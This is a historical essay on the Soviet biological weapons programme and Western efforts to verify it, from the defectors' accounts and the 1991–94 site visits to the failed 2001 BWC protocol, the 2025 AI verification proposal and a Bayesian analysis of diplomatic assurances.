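Historians disagree about how good the secret evidence was. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged it meagre and often dubious for the 1970s and only slightly better for the 1980s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Koblentz (2009) thought it was better than most people realise, although he noted that agencies have both underestimated and overestimated such programmes. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected Soviet sites, wrote that by the mid-1980s the two governments had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence (Kelly, 2002, *The Trilateral Agreement*). Some of the difference may come from access, because Leitenberg and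 Zilinskas could use only declassified reports and acknowledged that an unknown number were still secret.

Christopher Davis, who joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, said in PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that he and his colleagues knew "quite a lot of the bones" of the Soviet programme but lacked detail, especially about the weapons. They were still sure by the mid-to-late 1980s that a substantial offensive programme existed.

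Davis blamed academics for casting doubt on the evidence. He was hardly neutral about his critics, and the scientists who doubted the Sverdlovsk charge had found real gaps in the government's case. There were sceptics inside government too, including a senior British policy official who in 1979 called any biological weapons threat nebulous. Davis thought a myth had grown up after 1969 that the Americans had given up their biological weapons because they did not work, and that the Soviet Union would therefore not want them either. He believed the American programme had been highly successful and that Nixon had ended it for broader political reasons.

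### What Pasechnik added

Accounts of the defection vary. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris during a visit to France, and that British intelligence verified his identity and flew him to England within hours. Urban wrote in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993) that he defected on a business trip to Britain. Zilinskas's 2016 paper dates the defection to March 1989, but the other sources that give a month put it in October.

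Pasechnik told Urban that he had left because the work disgusted him and he wanted to help stop it. He said nobody had ever told him directly what his institute was for, and that he had worked it out from top secret documents sent to him as director. He estimated that Biopreparat spent 100 million roubles a year and employed 25,000 people, somewhat fewer than in Alibek's figures.

Western analysts had argued over whether any Soviet programme was tactical, meant to help win a battle, or strategic, meant to decide a whole war by striking at a country's population. The first message Davis received about the debriefing indicated that at least a large part of the programme was strategic. For him this was the worst news, and he said his heart sank as he read it.

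Pasechnik could also explain how the sites fitted together. He had received orders from the military while working at a nominally civilian institute. Satellite photographs of Obolensk, or a visiting biologist's questions about its published research, would not have revealed that the military was giving orders there. He also knew several other institutes well enough to describe what was in particular buildings, so anyone who got inside could test his claims.

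A remark he made during his debriefing also prompted the CIA to study what Soviet officials had believed about the United States after 1969. Through that study, the agency rediscovered an American operation that had fed Moscow false reports that the US weapons programme was continuing.

### The protest and the denials

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that President Bush did not mention biological weapons when he met Gorbachev at Malta in early December 1989. Hoffman published internal papers that Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, had kept. They show Soviet officials preparing for awkward questions within weeks of the summit.

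On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected five days later. He insisted that there had been no accident at the military site and added that an exchange would contradict every earlier Soviet claim that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee officials, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had had no right to disclose such information.

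Yazov's second objection shows how hard it had become to admit even part of the truth. Soviet diplomats had denied everything for years, so doing so would have cast doubt on all their other statements.

The American and British ambassadors, Jack Matlock and Rodric Braithwaite, delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. This date comes from notes taken by the Soviet official who received them, which are better evidence than Leitenberg's date of mid-March. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote to Gorbachev at his request. He gave a selective history of the programme and claimed that the Americans had one too. But he also told Gorbachev that by 1985 the Ministry of Defence had developed twelve biological weapons formulations and the means to use them.

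Two days after that, the US secretary of state, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to see the monastery at Zagorsk. The Ministry of Defence had its secret virology institute in the same town. In the car on the way, with only two interpreters present, Baker handed Shevardnadze a paper on what the Americans knew. By Baker's account, Shevardnadze said that "he didn't think it could be so" but would check.

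Bush raised the subject privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July, and at the end of that month officials met in Zaikov's office to draft the reply. Shevardnadze's notes for 1 August read, "We have no biological weapons." He alluded to the episode in his memoirs, adding that lying is always unproductive.

Some of the diplomats knew the denials were false. Biopreparat and the Military Industrial Commission wrote one reply, which Alibek delivered to the Foreign Ministry. Karpov reportedly told him that he knew who Alibek was and that nothing in the document was true.

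Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 when Bush, Margaret Thatcher, their foreign ministers or other senior officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme. Gorbachev first said he did not know and would find out. Later he said there was nothing to find, and added that he had heard the Americans had such weapons.

Leitenberg says the Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew, but Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear. There is some evidence that Gorbachev knew before then. Zilinskas reports that in 1987 he approved a secret decree to scale the programme back gradually, which he could hardly have done without knowing about it. The exact date matters little for the denials, because Zaikov's letter preceded them all. The military habitually lied to Gorbachev and may have misled him about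 the programme's size, but he could not have believed that it did not exist.

The Politburo papers record discussion of the programme, under the name "Special Problems", from November 1986. The American and Soviet academies had met in Moscow a month earlier to talk about biological weapons, but there is no sign that their meeting prompted the discussion. The more likely cause was the negotiation of a chemical weapons treaty, which threatened to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet factories. The proposal was to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme, though destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. The prospect of inspections influenced Soviet planning well before any inspector arrived, but it mainly encouraged officials to get rid of evidence.

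Gorbachev's weak position helps explain why so many appeals failed. He was losing control of Eastern Europe and several Soviet republics, food was running short, and by late 1990 he was relying on the army and the KGB, the institutions he would have had to confront. The Americans and British did not want to weaken him further, so they kept their protests private and promised not to embarrass him. This kept the talks going and eventually got their experts into Soviet institutes, but it also meant that Gorbachev faced no public consequences for denying the programme.

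### Four institutes in January 1991

In 1990 Gorbachev invited the Americans and British to visit Biopreparat's facilities. The invitation was unconditional at first, but by late that year Soviet officials expected return visits to Western sites. The negotiators agreed in advance on the exact institutes, the length of each visit, the size of the team and the rules for access and recording. According to Kelly, the long negotiations gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

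The joint team spent two weeks at four sites: the immunology institute at Chekhov and the microbiology institute at Obolensk, both south of Moscow; the molecular biology institute at Koltsovo in Siberia; and Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad. The governments had chosen these sites because Pasechnik knew them well. Teams could have no more than 15 members, including interpreters and support staff. The members had technical, diplomatic or intelligence expertise but little experience of arms control, and few of them had inspected for biological weapons before.

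The hosts used up the time with long speeches. They insisted on taking the photographs themselves and banned video. The visitors had no real chance to examine documents, and they argued with the hosts about taking samples.

At Obolensk the hosts refused entry to the plague laboratories and some test chambers, saying they were under quarantine. The visitors did get into one steel chamber, but the hosts said the light was broken. When a colleague passed Davis a small torch, a Soviet official grabbed his hand and held on for several minutes, apparently thinking the torch was a secret sampling device. Inside, the visitors found heavy dents in the door, consistent with explosions there. The hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it fitted badly.

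At Koltsovo, technical staff said that they were doing research on smallpox. The virus should not have been in Siberia, because by international agreement the Soviet Union kept its smallpox samples in Moscow. Senior officials then contradicted the staff, and Davis's group had to wait in a room for an hour or more while their hosts made telephone calls. Only about 30 of the institute's 4,200 employees had the special "F" clearance for the offensive programme, so whoever mentioned smallpox may not have realised what the admission would mean to the visitors.

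In Leningrad, officials said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt. The former director had already spent months telling the visitors what the equipment was really for.

Many of the things they saw could have had peaceful uses. At Koltsovo, for example, the staff said their system for modelling how airborne particles travel over towns was a way to study pollution from chimneys, and Davis conceded that it could do that. He thought that at an open institute almost any single project could pass as scientific curiosity. The combination of the projects, their scale and what he already knew from intelligence persuaded him.

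This reasoning is risky because inspectors who expect to find weapons may interpret every evasion as proof. Kelly acknowledged that other intelligence can influence the technical judgements made on such visits. But the evidence of a dented steel door and a public contradiction between scientists and their managers did not depend on Pasechnik's word, and a civilian institute would have had no obvious reason to hide a test chamber. Kelly concluded that the visits produced no "smoking gun" but confirmed the American and British assessments and the accuracy of Pasechnik's account of the sites visited.

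Alibek was on the Soviet side during the visits. He later confirmed to the Americans that the hosts had deceived the team, both while preparing for the visits and during them.

### The Soviet team in the United States

The return visit took place in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was dissolving. Soviet officials chose four places and did not ask to see any in Britain:

- Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, the Army's test site
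- the Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick, which Soviet academicians had toured in 1988
- the National Center for Toxicological Research at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, on the site of the old weapons factory
- the Salk Institute's government services division in Pennsylvania, which supplied vaccines to the armed forces.

The visitors saw derelict filling lines, decaying storage bunkers and old production vessels at Pine Bluff, and partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick. The test grids at Dugway still worked because the Army had used them for defensive research during the 1990–91 Gulf War. Davis told PBS Frontline that the American hosts described their former programme in extraordinary detail, including things that people in the United States and Britain had never heard. The hosts hoped that Moscow would be equally open in return.

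The Soviet team included diplomats and people from Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defence. Davis thought some of them accepted that the American programme was over. Others argued in Moscow that the United States could restore the old plants within months, so Russia should keep something in reserve. Davis called the idea of a quick restoration nonsense. Officially, the Soviet Union claimed that the Americans had a mothballed capability. Kelly regarded this claim as an obvious attempt to offset Western concerns about Soviet sites.

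The claim may have been tactical, but a sincere sceptic could also have made it. An abandoned weapons plant and one that its owner hopes to reopen can look much the same to a visitor. The rust was evidence against a secret reserve at those sites, but it did not rule out the old theory in Moscow that the work had moved to private companies. The American and British team had the same difficulty interpreting dual-use equipment, but it had a witness from inside the Soviet programme. Soviet intelligence had never found a comparable witness in the United States, because there was no programme to describe.

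### Yeltsin's admission

In early 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of an independent Russia, stopped in Britain on his way to the United States. He told the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that he had discovered the programme was still going and felt Gorbachev had deceived him. According to Davis, Yeltsin said he would try to close the institutes, wanted to sack those in charge and hoped to move the scientists to useful biotechnology.

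Leitenberg writes that the Americans forced Yeltsin to admit the programme publicly as well. The admission was still important evidence, because it came from a government with access to the records and a strong interest in denying the programme. In April 1992 Yeltsin ordered the work to stop. Some months later his Foreign Ministry declared to the United Nations that offensive research had taken place at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, among other sites. The hosts at all three had given the visitors innocent explanations in January 1991.

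Not all the institutes followed the new line. When Urban visited the Leningrad institute in December 1992, he told Pasechnik's successor, Yevgeny Sventitsky, that officials in Moscow had confirmed its role. Sventitsky still said the institute had never had direct contact with making biological weapons. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe him. Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, admitted that his ministry did not really know what Biopreparat was doing. "When we speak to those people they say 'no'," he said. "So what can we do?"

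Yeltsin, too, may not have known about all of the programme. In August 1992 Hurd and the American secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote to the Russian foreign minister that parts of it seemed to be continuing "covertly and without his knowledge". Their letter led to the trilateral statement of September 1992, in which Russia promised access to its laboratories. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the military officials who had run the programme and had advised him in January to continue it, but he never dismissed them.

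### How far to trust the defectors

Alibek resigned from Biopreparat in 1992 and left for the United States with his family. *Biohazard*, by Alibek and Handelman, says he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the organisation's work. Kelly, who knew the intelligence from both defectors, thought Alibek had a better overview than Pasechnik, as one would expect of a deputy head of Biopreparat.

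Pasechnik and Alibek both had reasons to shape their stories. They needed their host governments to value what they knew, and they had to explain years of work on weapons. Pasechnik's most convenient claim is that he did not know about the BWC. He may have been telling the truth, since *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles that said what it banned. Still, it would be odd if the director of an institute had heard less about it than Alibek did as a new recruit.

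None of this affects the central claim that Biopreparat was running an offensive programme. The two men defected three years apart and agreed on the main points, and the 1991 visits and the Russian declaration supported their accounts.

In a 1998 interview published in Tucker (1999), *Biological weapons in the former Soviet Union*, Alibek discussed military doctrine, delivery and the Sverdlovsk outbreak as well as Biopreparat, which he had helped to run. His most disputed claim is that the Soviet Union could send biological weapons to the United States on long-range missiles. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the Soviet Union began developing such a system for the SS-18 missile in the 1970s but never completed or tested it. Alibek had apparently not mentioned it in his official debriefings. Davis, however, spoke of the missile capability as a real achievement. He may have had secret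 evidence, but he did not describe any, and the specific denial by Leitenberg and Zilinskas is more convincing. Alibek may have mistaken an unfinished project for a working weapon, either because he misremembered or because he had heard about it second-hand.

The armed forces were responsible for missiles, and neither defector had worked in the larger and more important military part of the programme. American researchers also interviewed former high-level Soviet planners about military strategy between 1990 and 1993, but Zilinskas searched the two resulting volumes and did not find the words "biology" or "biological".

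## Access to Russian laboratories after the admission, 1992–2026

In September 1992 Russia promised American and British experts free access to its civilian biological laboratories. Four site visits followed before the process broke down. American research grants later got foreigners into more than thirty of the former weapons institutes, though the grants carried no inspection rights. Neither inspectors nor grant-givers got into the Ministry of Defence's microbiology institutes, which had been at the centre of the old programme.

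### What Russia agreed to

American and British officials negotiated the trilateral statement in Moscow with a delegation under Grigory Berdennikov, the deputy foreign minister. The text, printed in the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), allowed experts to visit any non-military biological site at any time. They could take samples, interview staff and make video recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. After the first visits, Russian experts would get comparable access in the United States and Britain.

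The passage on military laboratories describes the same kind of access in the same words, so a quick reader could have taken the two passages for the same promise. But for military laboratories the governments agreed only to set up working groups to "address" the subject, and any visits would have to be reciprocal. Because the Ministry of Defence had directed the whole offensive programme, the governments had left the more important half of the agreement for later.

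Russia also reported that it had cut the staff of its military biological programmes by half and their research funds by 30%. Leitenberg points out that in February Yeltsin and his military adviser had promised to spend nothing. The smaller cut does not prove that weapons work continued, because the BWC allowed Russia a defensive programme, which needed staff. But the ministry kept most of its research money, and outsiders could not see how the ministry spent it.

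### Eight visits

The first event under the agreement took place in November 1992, when American and British experts went to observe an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered into Pasechnik's old institute in St Petersburg (formerly Leningrad). According to Kelly, the observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian academics on the commission looked on. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper. The inquiry and the work they saw at the institute deeply frustrated the observers.

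The regular visits took place over the next two years.

| Dates | Host | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| 5–16 October 1993 | Russia | Veterinary virology institute at Pokrov; chemical plant at Berdsk |
| 10–21 January 1994 | Russia | Chemical plant at Omutninsk; microbiology institute at Obolensk |
| 15 February–2 March 1994 | United States | Pfizer sites at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut; Plum Island Animal Disease Center, New York |
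| 22–25 March 1994 | Britain | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

The dates come from a minister's answer in Hansard (1999). He refused to name the sites, citing commercial confidentiality, and Kelly published the names three years later. An earlier answer in Hansard (1994) gives five Russian sites instead of four, presumably because it includes the St Petersburg site.

At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visitors found evidence of activity since 1975 that did not fit a civilian purpose. They saw test chambers, space for weapon-filling machines, and large production lines in hardened buildings. They also had information from Alibek, who knew two of the three sites from his own work.

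Each side could choose only four sites, so the definition of a site mattered. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. The Russians insisted on defining each site by its legal boundaries and would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. This rule suited a programme that planners had divided among several ministries.

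The Russian teams found little in the West. Vigo had a plant for producing anthrax and filling weapons, but it dated from the Second World War and was falling apart. The Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax, when in fact it had packaged a vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene personally before it would let them in. Kelly thought it unlikely that the visits had harmed Pfizer's business, but the visits alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry.

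### How the process ended

In April 1994 the negotiators met in London, where they discussed "Rules of the Road" for visiting military laboratories. The resulting rules limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives beforehand. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. The Russians did not give theirs until a meeting in Moscow that autumn, and their account fell well short of what the Americans and British expected.

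American officials were impatient by then. Two more people had defected from the Russian programme, in the winter of 1992 and the autumn of 1993. According to Leitenberg, officials said in April 1994 that they had evidence that offensive work was continuing and that Yeltsin's decrees had "not filtered down to the working levels".

David Franz, a US Army colonel on the American team, remembered the Moscow talks more warmly. In an interview published by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), he said the chief American negotiator sent him and a Russian colonel into another room with a disputed passage because it was "only science". They settled it in about twenty minutes, and at the next break they were talking about their children. Franz came to think the West should have sent more scientists and tried less hard to extract confessions. He may be right about the tone, but the talks were stuck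 on whether foreigners could enter Russian military institutes, which two colonels could not have decided.

The Moscow agenda also included laboratories that the three countries ran abroad. These were an old Soviet concern, which Ivanov had raised with Lederberg. The former Soviet sites in newly independent republics posed a similar problem, which the three governments never solved.

At a summit in May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to open its military sites that August, but a year later no visit had taken place. The last step was a letter in April 1996 from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher. Kelly says it went unanswered. He blames all three governments for lacking resolve, and adds that London and Washington had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed.

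Kelly also thought that confidence in the process began to erode when Moscow demanded return visits. Those visits shifted attention from Russia, which had admitted breaking the treaty, to two countries that had not. But he conceded that reciprocity kept the process going. Russian institute directors had spent their careers guarding secrets and probably found it easier to admit foreigners if Russians were inspecting American laboratories too. The number of visits on each side could never have balanced, though, because Russia had dozens of sites worth visiting.

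### Grants instead of inspections

Meanwhile the institutes were running out of money. The budget at Obolensk fell from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999. Senior scientists told auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, that they earned $40 to $80 a month (*Biological Weapons*, 2000). According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, Igor Domaradskij, the former Biopreparat scientist, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 and apparently got no reply. Iranian delegations toured several institutes, and some delegations offered jobs paying up to $5,000 a month.

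In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to pay former weapons scientists for peaceful research. It began to fund biologists in 1994. By the end of 1999 the centre and a similar programme at the US Department of Energy had put about $20 million of American money into biological projects. The grants supported more than 2,200 people, at least 745 of them senior weapons scientists. The centre paid the scientists directly so that their institutes could not divert the money. Each project had a foreign collaborator, who typically visited at least once a year.

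The grants led to more access than the inspections had. American officials and scientists gained some access to more than 30 of about 50 non-military institutes, including 15 of the 20 in Russia that the State Department considered most important. When GAO auditors visited six of these institutes in December 1999, the directors invited them to tour laboratories and let them take photographs, a freedom the visitors of January 1991 had not had. At Koltsovo, the auditors saw one of the institute's two large test chambers.

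Money explains much of the difference. An institute that depended on American grants risked losing the next project if its director refused access. The funded work also gave better evidence than a tour, because collaborators could follow results over several years and auditors could check the accounts. In January 2000 the US Department of Defense told Congress that it had "high confidence" that institutes such as Koltsovo and Obolensk were not then doing offensive work.

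Kelly was less impressed and wrote that such programmes rarely gave any insight into the past or convincing proof that Russia was now complying with the BWC. The two judgements are compatible, because the Pentagon was talking about institutes that took American money and Kelly was talking about the whole country. At least 15 non-military institutes had received nothing from the centre. Even at the institutes it had funded, most of the senior scientists GAO met said the funded projects took up between a quarter and three-quarters of their year, so their sponsors did not know about all of their work.

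Long stays would have revealed more. For the most sensitive projects, such as smallpox research at Koltsovo, the Americans planned to station a scientist at the institute to work in the same laboratory as the Russians, at a cost of about $250,000 a year. But by the spring of 2000 Russia had not agreed to let foreign scientists live and work at its institutes, and most contact still consisted of short visits, emails and audits.

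The grants also risked keeping a weapons programme alive. Alibek told the auditors that Biopreparat's leaders tolerated foreign funding because it kept their former institutes intact at no cost to themselves. Biopreparat had recently dismissed the director of an institute that received a lot of American money, which suggests that it still had power over institutes it no longer funded. American officials admitted that no safeguard would stop a scientist from later taking new skills to a closed military laboratory. They thought it would be worse to leave the scientists for Iran to recruit, and said they had classified evidence that the programmes had discouraged at least 15 institutes from working with countries like Iran.

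### The academies after 1992

The US National Academy of Sciences moved from discussing inspections to arranging joint research. Beginning in 1996, it used Pentagon money to launch eight pilot projects on dangerous diseases through the Moscow centre. The next year a committee under Lederberg recommended a five-year programme costing about $38.5 million, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997). American scientists would do experiments alongside their Russian colleagues. Lederberg said the research could also help someone make weapons and called the risk "genuine", but he thought careful monitoring would keep it low.

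Through the new access, the academies also learned something unexpected about their old hosts. GAO's auditors visited the Pushchino branch of the Shemyakin Institute, whose Moscow headquarters had hosted the academies' talks in October 1986. They toured a large building for breeding and testing animals, the most modern at any of the former weapons institutes. The Soviet Ministry of Defence had built it for $18 million in 1989, the year Lederberg's group toured the institute in Moscow.

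Medical research also needs animals, so the building does not prove that the institute was doing weapons work. But its director would surely have known who was paying for it, and by April 1989 the director was Ivanov, the chairman of the Soviet delegation. He therefore probably knew that the army was interested in his institute, though it is still unclear how much he knew about weapons.

### The closed military institutes

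American and Russian officers met at a military academy in Tambov in December 1998 and agreed in principle to exchange visits to their biological defence laboratories. In March 2000 American officials told GAO that they still had no access to the Russian military's laboratories. The Russian Ministry of Defence was running at least four former weapons institutes, and the generals who had directed the Soviet programme now ran its much smaller defensive successor. Kelly considered Biopreparat, which the Americans had come to know well, to have been on the periphery of the Soviet programme, useful for its expertise and respectable appearance.

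### What records revealed in Iraq

United Nations inspectors in Iraq had powers that nobody ever had in Russia, because the Security Council had imposed them after the Gulf War. Several of the trilateral inspectors also worked in Iraq. In the autumn of 1997 the UN team found a confidential document at an Iraqi ministry describing long negotiations with an official Russian delegation. The negotiations had ended in July 1995 with a deal to sell Iraq a large fermentation vessel. Iraq said the vessel was for making animal feed, but before the war it had used a similar feed plant to produce biological weapons.

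It is not known whether the Russians delivered the vessel. The inspectors might therefore have found nothing by touring Iraqi factories, but they learned the buyer, the seller, the date and the stated purpose from the paperwork.

Iraq also showed that concealment, which had been good evidence of weapons work at Obolensk in 1991, could be a poor guide to what a country actually had. Kelly wrote in 2002 that it was "remotely possible" that both Iraq and Russia had truly ended their programmes, but that neither had co-operated enough to remove distrust. After the 2003 invasion, American search teams found no active Iraqi programme.

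### The protocol that failed in 2001

The parties to the BWC were meanwhile trying to add verification to the treaty itself. An expert group under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth first met in the spring of 1992. The United Nations conference of the parties had asked it to look for measures that could show whether a state was developing or keeping biological weapons. From 1995 a second group negotiated a binding protocol. Its instructions called for measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible" (Dando and Whitby, 2025). The trilateral visits had just shown that it was hard to achieve both.

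In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said the traditional approach, which had worked well for many other weapons, was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that states knew of the American criticisms, but few expected the United States to reject the negotiations as well as the text. Kelly thought the drug industry's anger over the Russian visits of 1994 had contributed to the rejection. If he was right, Russia's demand for reciprocity helped defeat a protocol that would also have applied to Russia.

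In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects, including a mock germ factory and a model of a Soviet bomblet. The Pentagon called them defensive and legal. But according to Rissanen, the United States had reportedly left them out of its annual declarations, and some observers concluded that it had opposed the protocol because it wanted to keep inspectors away from such work.

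President Bush proposed seven other measures in November, such as national criminal laws and a code of conduct for scientists. Diplomats and outside experts who had worked on the protocol thought these could be useful but would do little for verification. On 7 December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to end, the American delegation demanded that the parties end the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year. With the Americans out of the talks, it was easy for China, Iran and several other states to favour resuming them, though these states had resisted moving to a final text earlier in 2001.

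Mahley's argument about detection had some merit. Even Kelly, who wanted inspections, doubted that any existing procedure could establish whether Russia had permanently given up its weapons. But a protocol could still have been useful. If a state hiding a weapons programme has to declare sites and receive visitors, it must keep more false stories consistent, and more of its employees get a chance to contradict them, as the staff at Koltsovo did about smallpox.

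### Accusations since then

The US government still accuses Russia of violating the BWC. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that, in one annual review, the State Department found that Russia, China and North Korea had all failed to meet their commitments. The April 2025 edition of the review, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), also states that nobody ever verified the dismantling of an offensive programme that China ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s, according to The Washington Times (2025).

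Outside experts cannot easily test such findings. *Russia Biological Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, describes considerable uncertainty about whether Russia has dismantled what it inherited from the Soviet programme. In *The Unravelling* (2026), Leitenberg says more bluntly that Russia "does not care" about either the chemical or the biological weapons treaty. His judgement of Moscow's attitude is informed, but it does not show what is happening inside the closed institutes.

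In 2022 Russia made an accusation of its own, claiming that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine, where American threat-reduction programmes had funded laboratories. Those programmes were meant to make former Soviet laboratories more open, but Russia used them to support a charge of secrecy. It took the complaint to the Security Council under Article VI of the BWC, and the Council declined to open an investigation.

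In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked the UN Secretary-General to review how he investigates alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons, according to the Russian state media report *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (Sputnik, 2026). In 1988 the Security Council encouraged the Secretary-General to carry out such investigations, 17 years after the drafters of the BWC dropped a similar procedure. The investigations cover only the use of weapons, not secret production.

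### The working group and the American AI proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance, although the speech seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), Fluegel advised other governments to spend less time analysing the details and to use the political opening.

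The natural place to do so was a working group in Geneva that has been discussing how to strengthen the BWC. Its seven subjects include compliance and verification, and it is due to report to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the group's second-to-last session, in August 2026. Delegates made progress on a body to review new science, mainly on when it would report, but remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. They had five negotiating days left. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged stronger controls in a video address to the group on 7 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

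An AI system could help compare declarations, scientific papers, purchases and satellite images far faster than human analysts can. It would still need information that the BWC does not oblige anyone to provide. In the Soviet case, officials controlled the papers, purchase orders and declarations. Software might have noticed suspicious gaps in them, but analysts would still have needed access to the laboratories or help from someone inside to explain them.

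## What scientific contact could and could not reveal

In October 1986 the Soviet political scientist Schvedkov told Lederberg's group that the Biological Weapons Convention was working, and he probably believed it. A better judge of character would not have caught the deception, because most of the Soviet delegates were probably honest. The Americans could more usefully have asked whether delegates from a cheating country would have told them the same thing.

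### How much an assurance is worth

An assurance is evidence of compliance only if a complying state is more likely to give it than a cheating one. Intelligence analysts call this diagnosticity. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which outlines a method developed by the analyst Richards Heuer, recommends making a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then checking which items help to tell the explanations apart. Heuer's work is still widely influential, according to Niemoczynski's *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (2025).

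In such a table, a friendly remark from a Soviet biologist would have fitted "complying" and "cheating" almost equally well because of compartmentation. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose an American thinks the Soviet Union is as likely to be cheating as not, and a Soviet biologist assures him over dinner that all the work is peaceful. If the Soviet Union is complying, the chance of hearing this is 0.90, since a few scientists would rather not discuss the subject. If it is cheating, suppose that nine in ten of the biologists who meet foreigners know nothing about it, so they also give the assurance with probability 0.90. The tenth knows but lies poorly, and gives a convincing assurance with probability only 0.40. The chance of hearing the assurance if the state is cheating is therefore 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85.

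Bayes' rule gives the new odds of cheating:

odds after = odds before × (chance if cheating ÷ chance if complying)

The odds were 1 to 1, so they become 0.85 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.94 to 1. The American's estimate falls from 50% to about 49%.

Now he asks to visit a suspected institute, and his hosts refuse. Honest states sometimes refuse too, so suppose the chance of a refusal is 0.4 under compliance and 0.8 under cheating. The refusal doubles the odds of cheating, and his estimate rises to about 65%. It would take about twelve more assurances to cancel the refusal, if they were independent. In Moscow they would not have been, because the same two diplomats had briefed the whole Soviet delegation a week earlier.

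The speaker's knowledge matters far more here than the speaker's honesty. If the biologist at dinner were certain to know about any secret programme, and were just as bad at lying, the same assurance would cut the estimate from 50% to 31%. But few people knew, and some learned late. According to The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik recruited 400 scientists for his institute and realised what it was for only after it was running. If so, even the director of a weapons institute could for a time have given a sincere assurance.

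How much the refusal counts as evidence depends on how often honest states refuse. If they refused 60% of the time, the estimate would rise only to about 56%. Pfizer nearly kept the Russian inspectors out in 1994 to protect trade secrets.

A visit that the hosts allow should lower suspicion only if the visitors choose the site. With the original numbers, such a visit would bring the estimate down to about 24%. A cheating state can offer a harmless laboratory almost as readily as an honest one can, which is why the Leningrad visit of 1989 was such weak evidence.

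Talk between adversaries can be more informative than this. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can stand firm, back down, build arms, find new allies or strike first. In the model, even "cheap talk", meaning statements a state can make without giving anything up, can change what states believe about each other's intentions. This makes sense for threats, because a threat may provoke a dangerous response, which gives a bluffer a reason to keep quiet. A cheating state takes no such risk when it says that it is complying.

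By the same reasoning, remarks that hurt the speaker's own side deserve more weight. When technicians at Koltsovo said they were working on smallpox, the visitors had good reason to believe them.

People also believe assurances more readily when they already expect to hear them. Heuer concluded in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. The American delegates thought biological weapons were useless to a superpower, and several had reasons to doubt their own government's charges. When Lederberg wrote in 1986 that the Sverdlovsk doctors had left him in very little doubt, he was accepting a story that made sense to him from people who seemed sincere.

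### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the kinds of evidence in the Soviet case, from weakest to strongest, by how well they showed whether the country was running an offensive programme. The order is a judgement, and it would change for a narrower question.

| Evidence | What outsiders could tell from it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Whether a speaker seemed sincere | Most speakers did not know about the programme |
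| Guided visit | Whether the rooms on show fitted the hosts' description | Hosts chose the rooms or had time to prepare them |
| Long joint work | Whether a laboratory was doing the research it was paid for | Scientists spent much of their time on other projects, and the military sites stayed closed |
| Records | Who gave orders, paid and knew | The state kept them secret |
| Fieldwork | Which physical explanation of an event was right | It needed a physical trace and permission to look for it |
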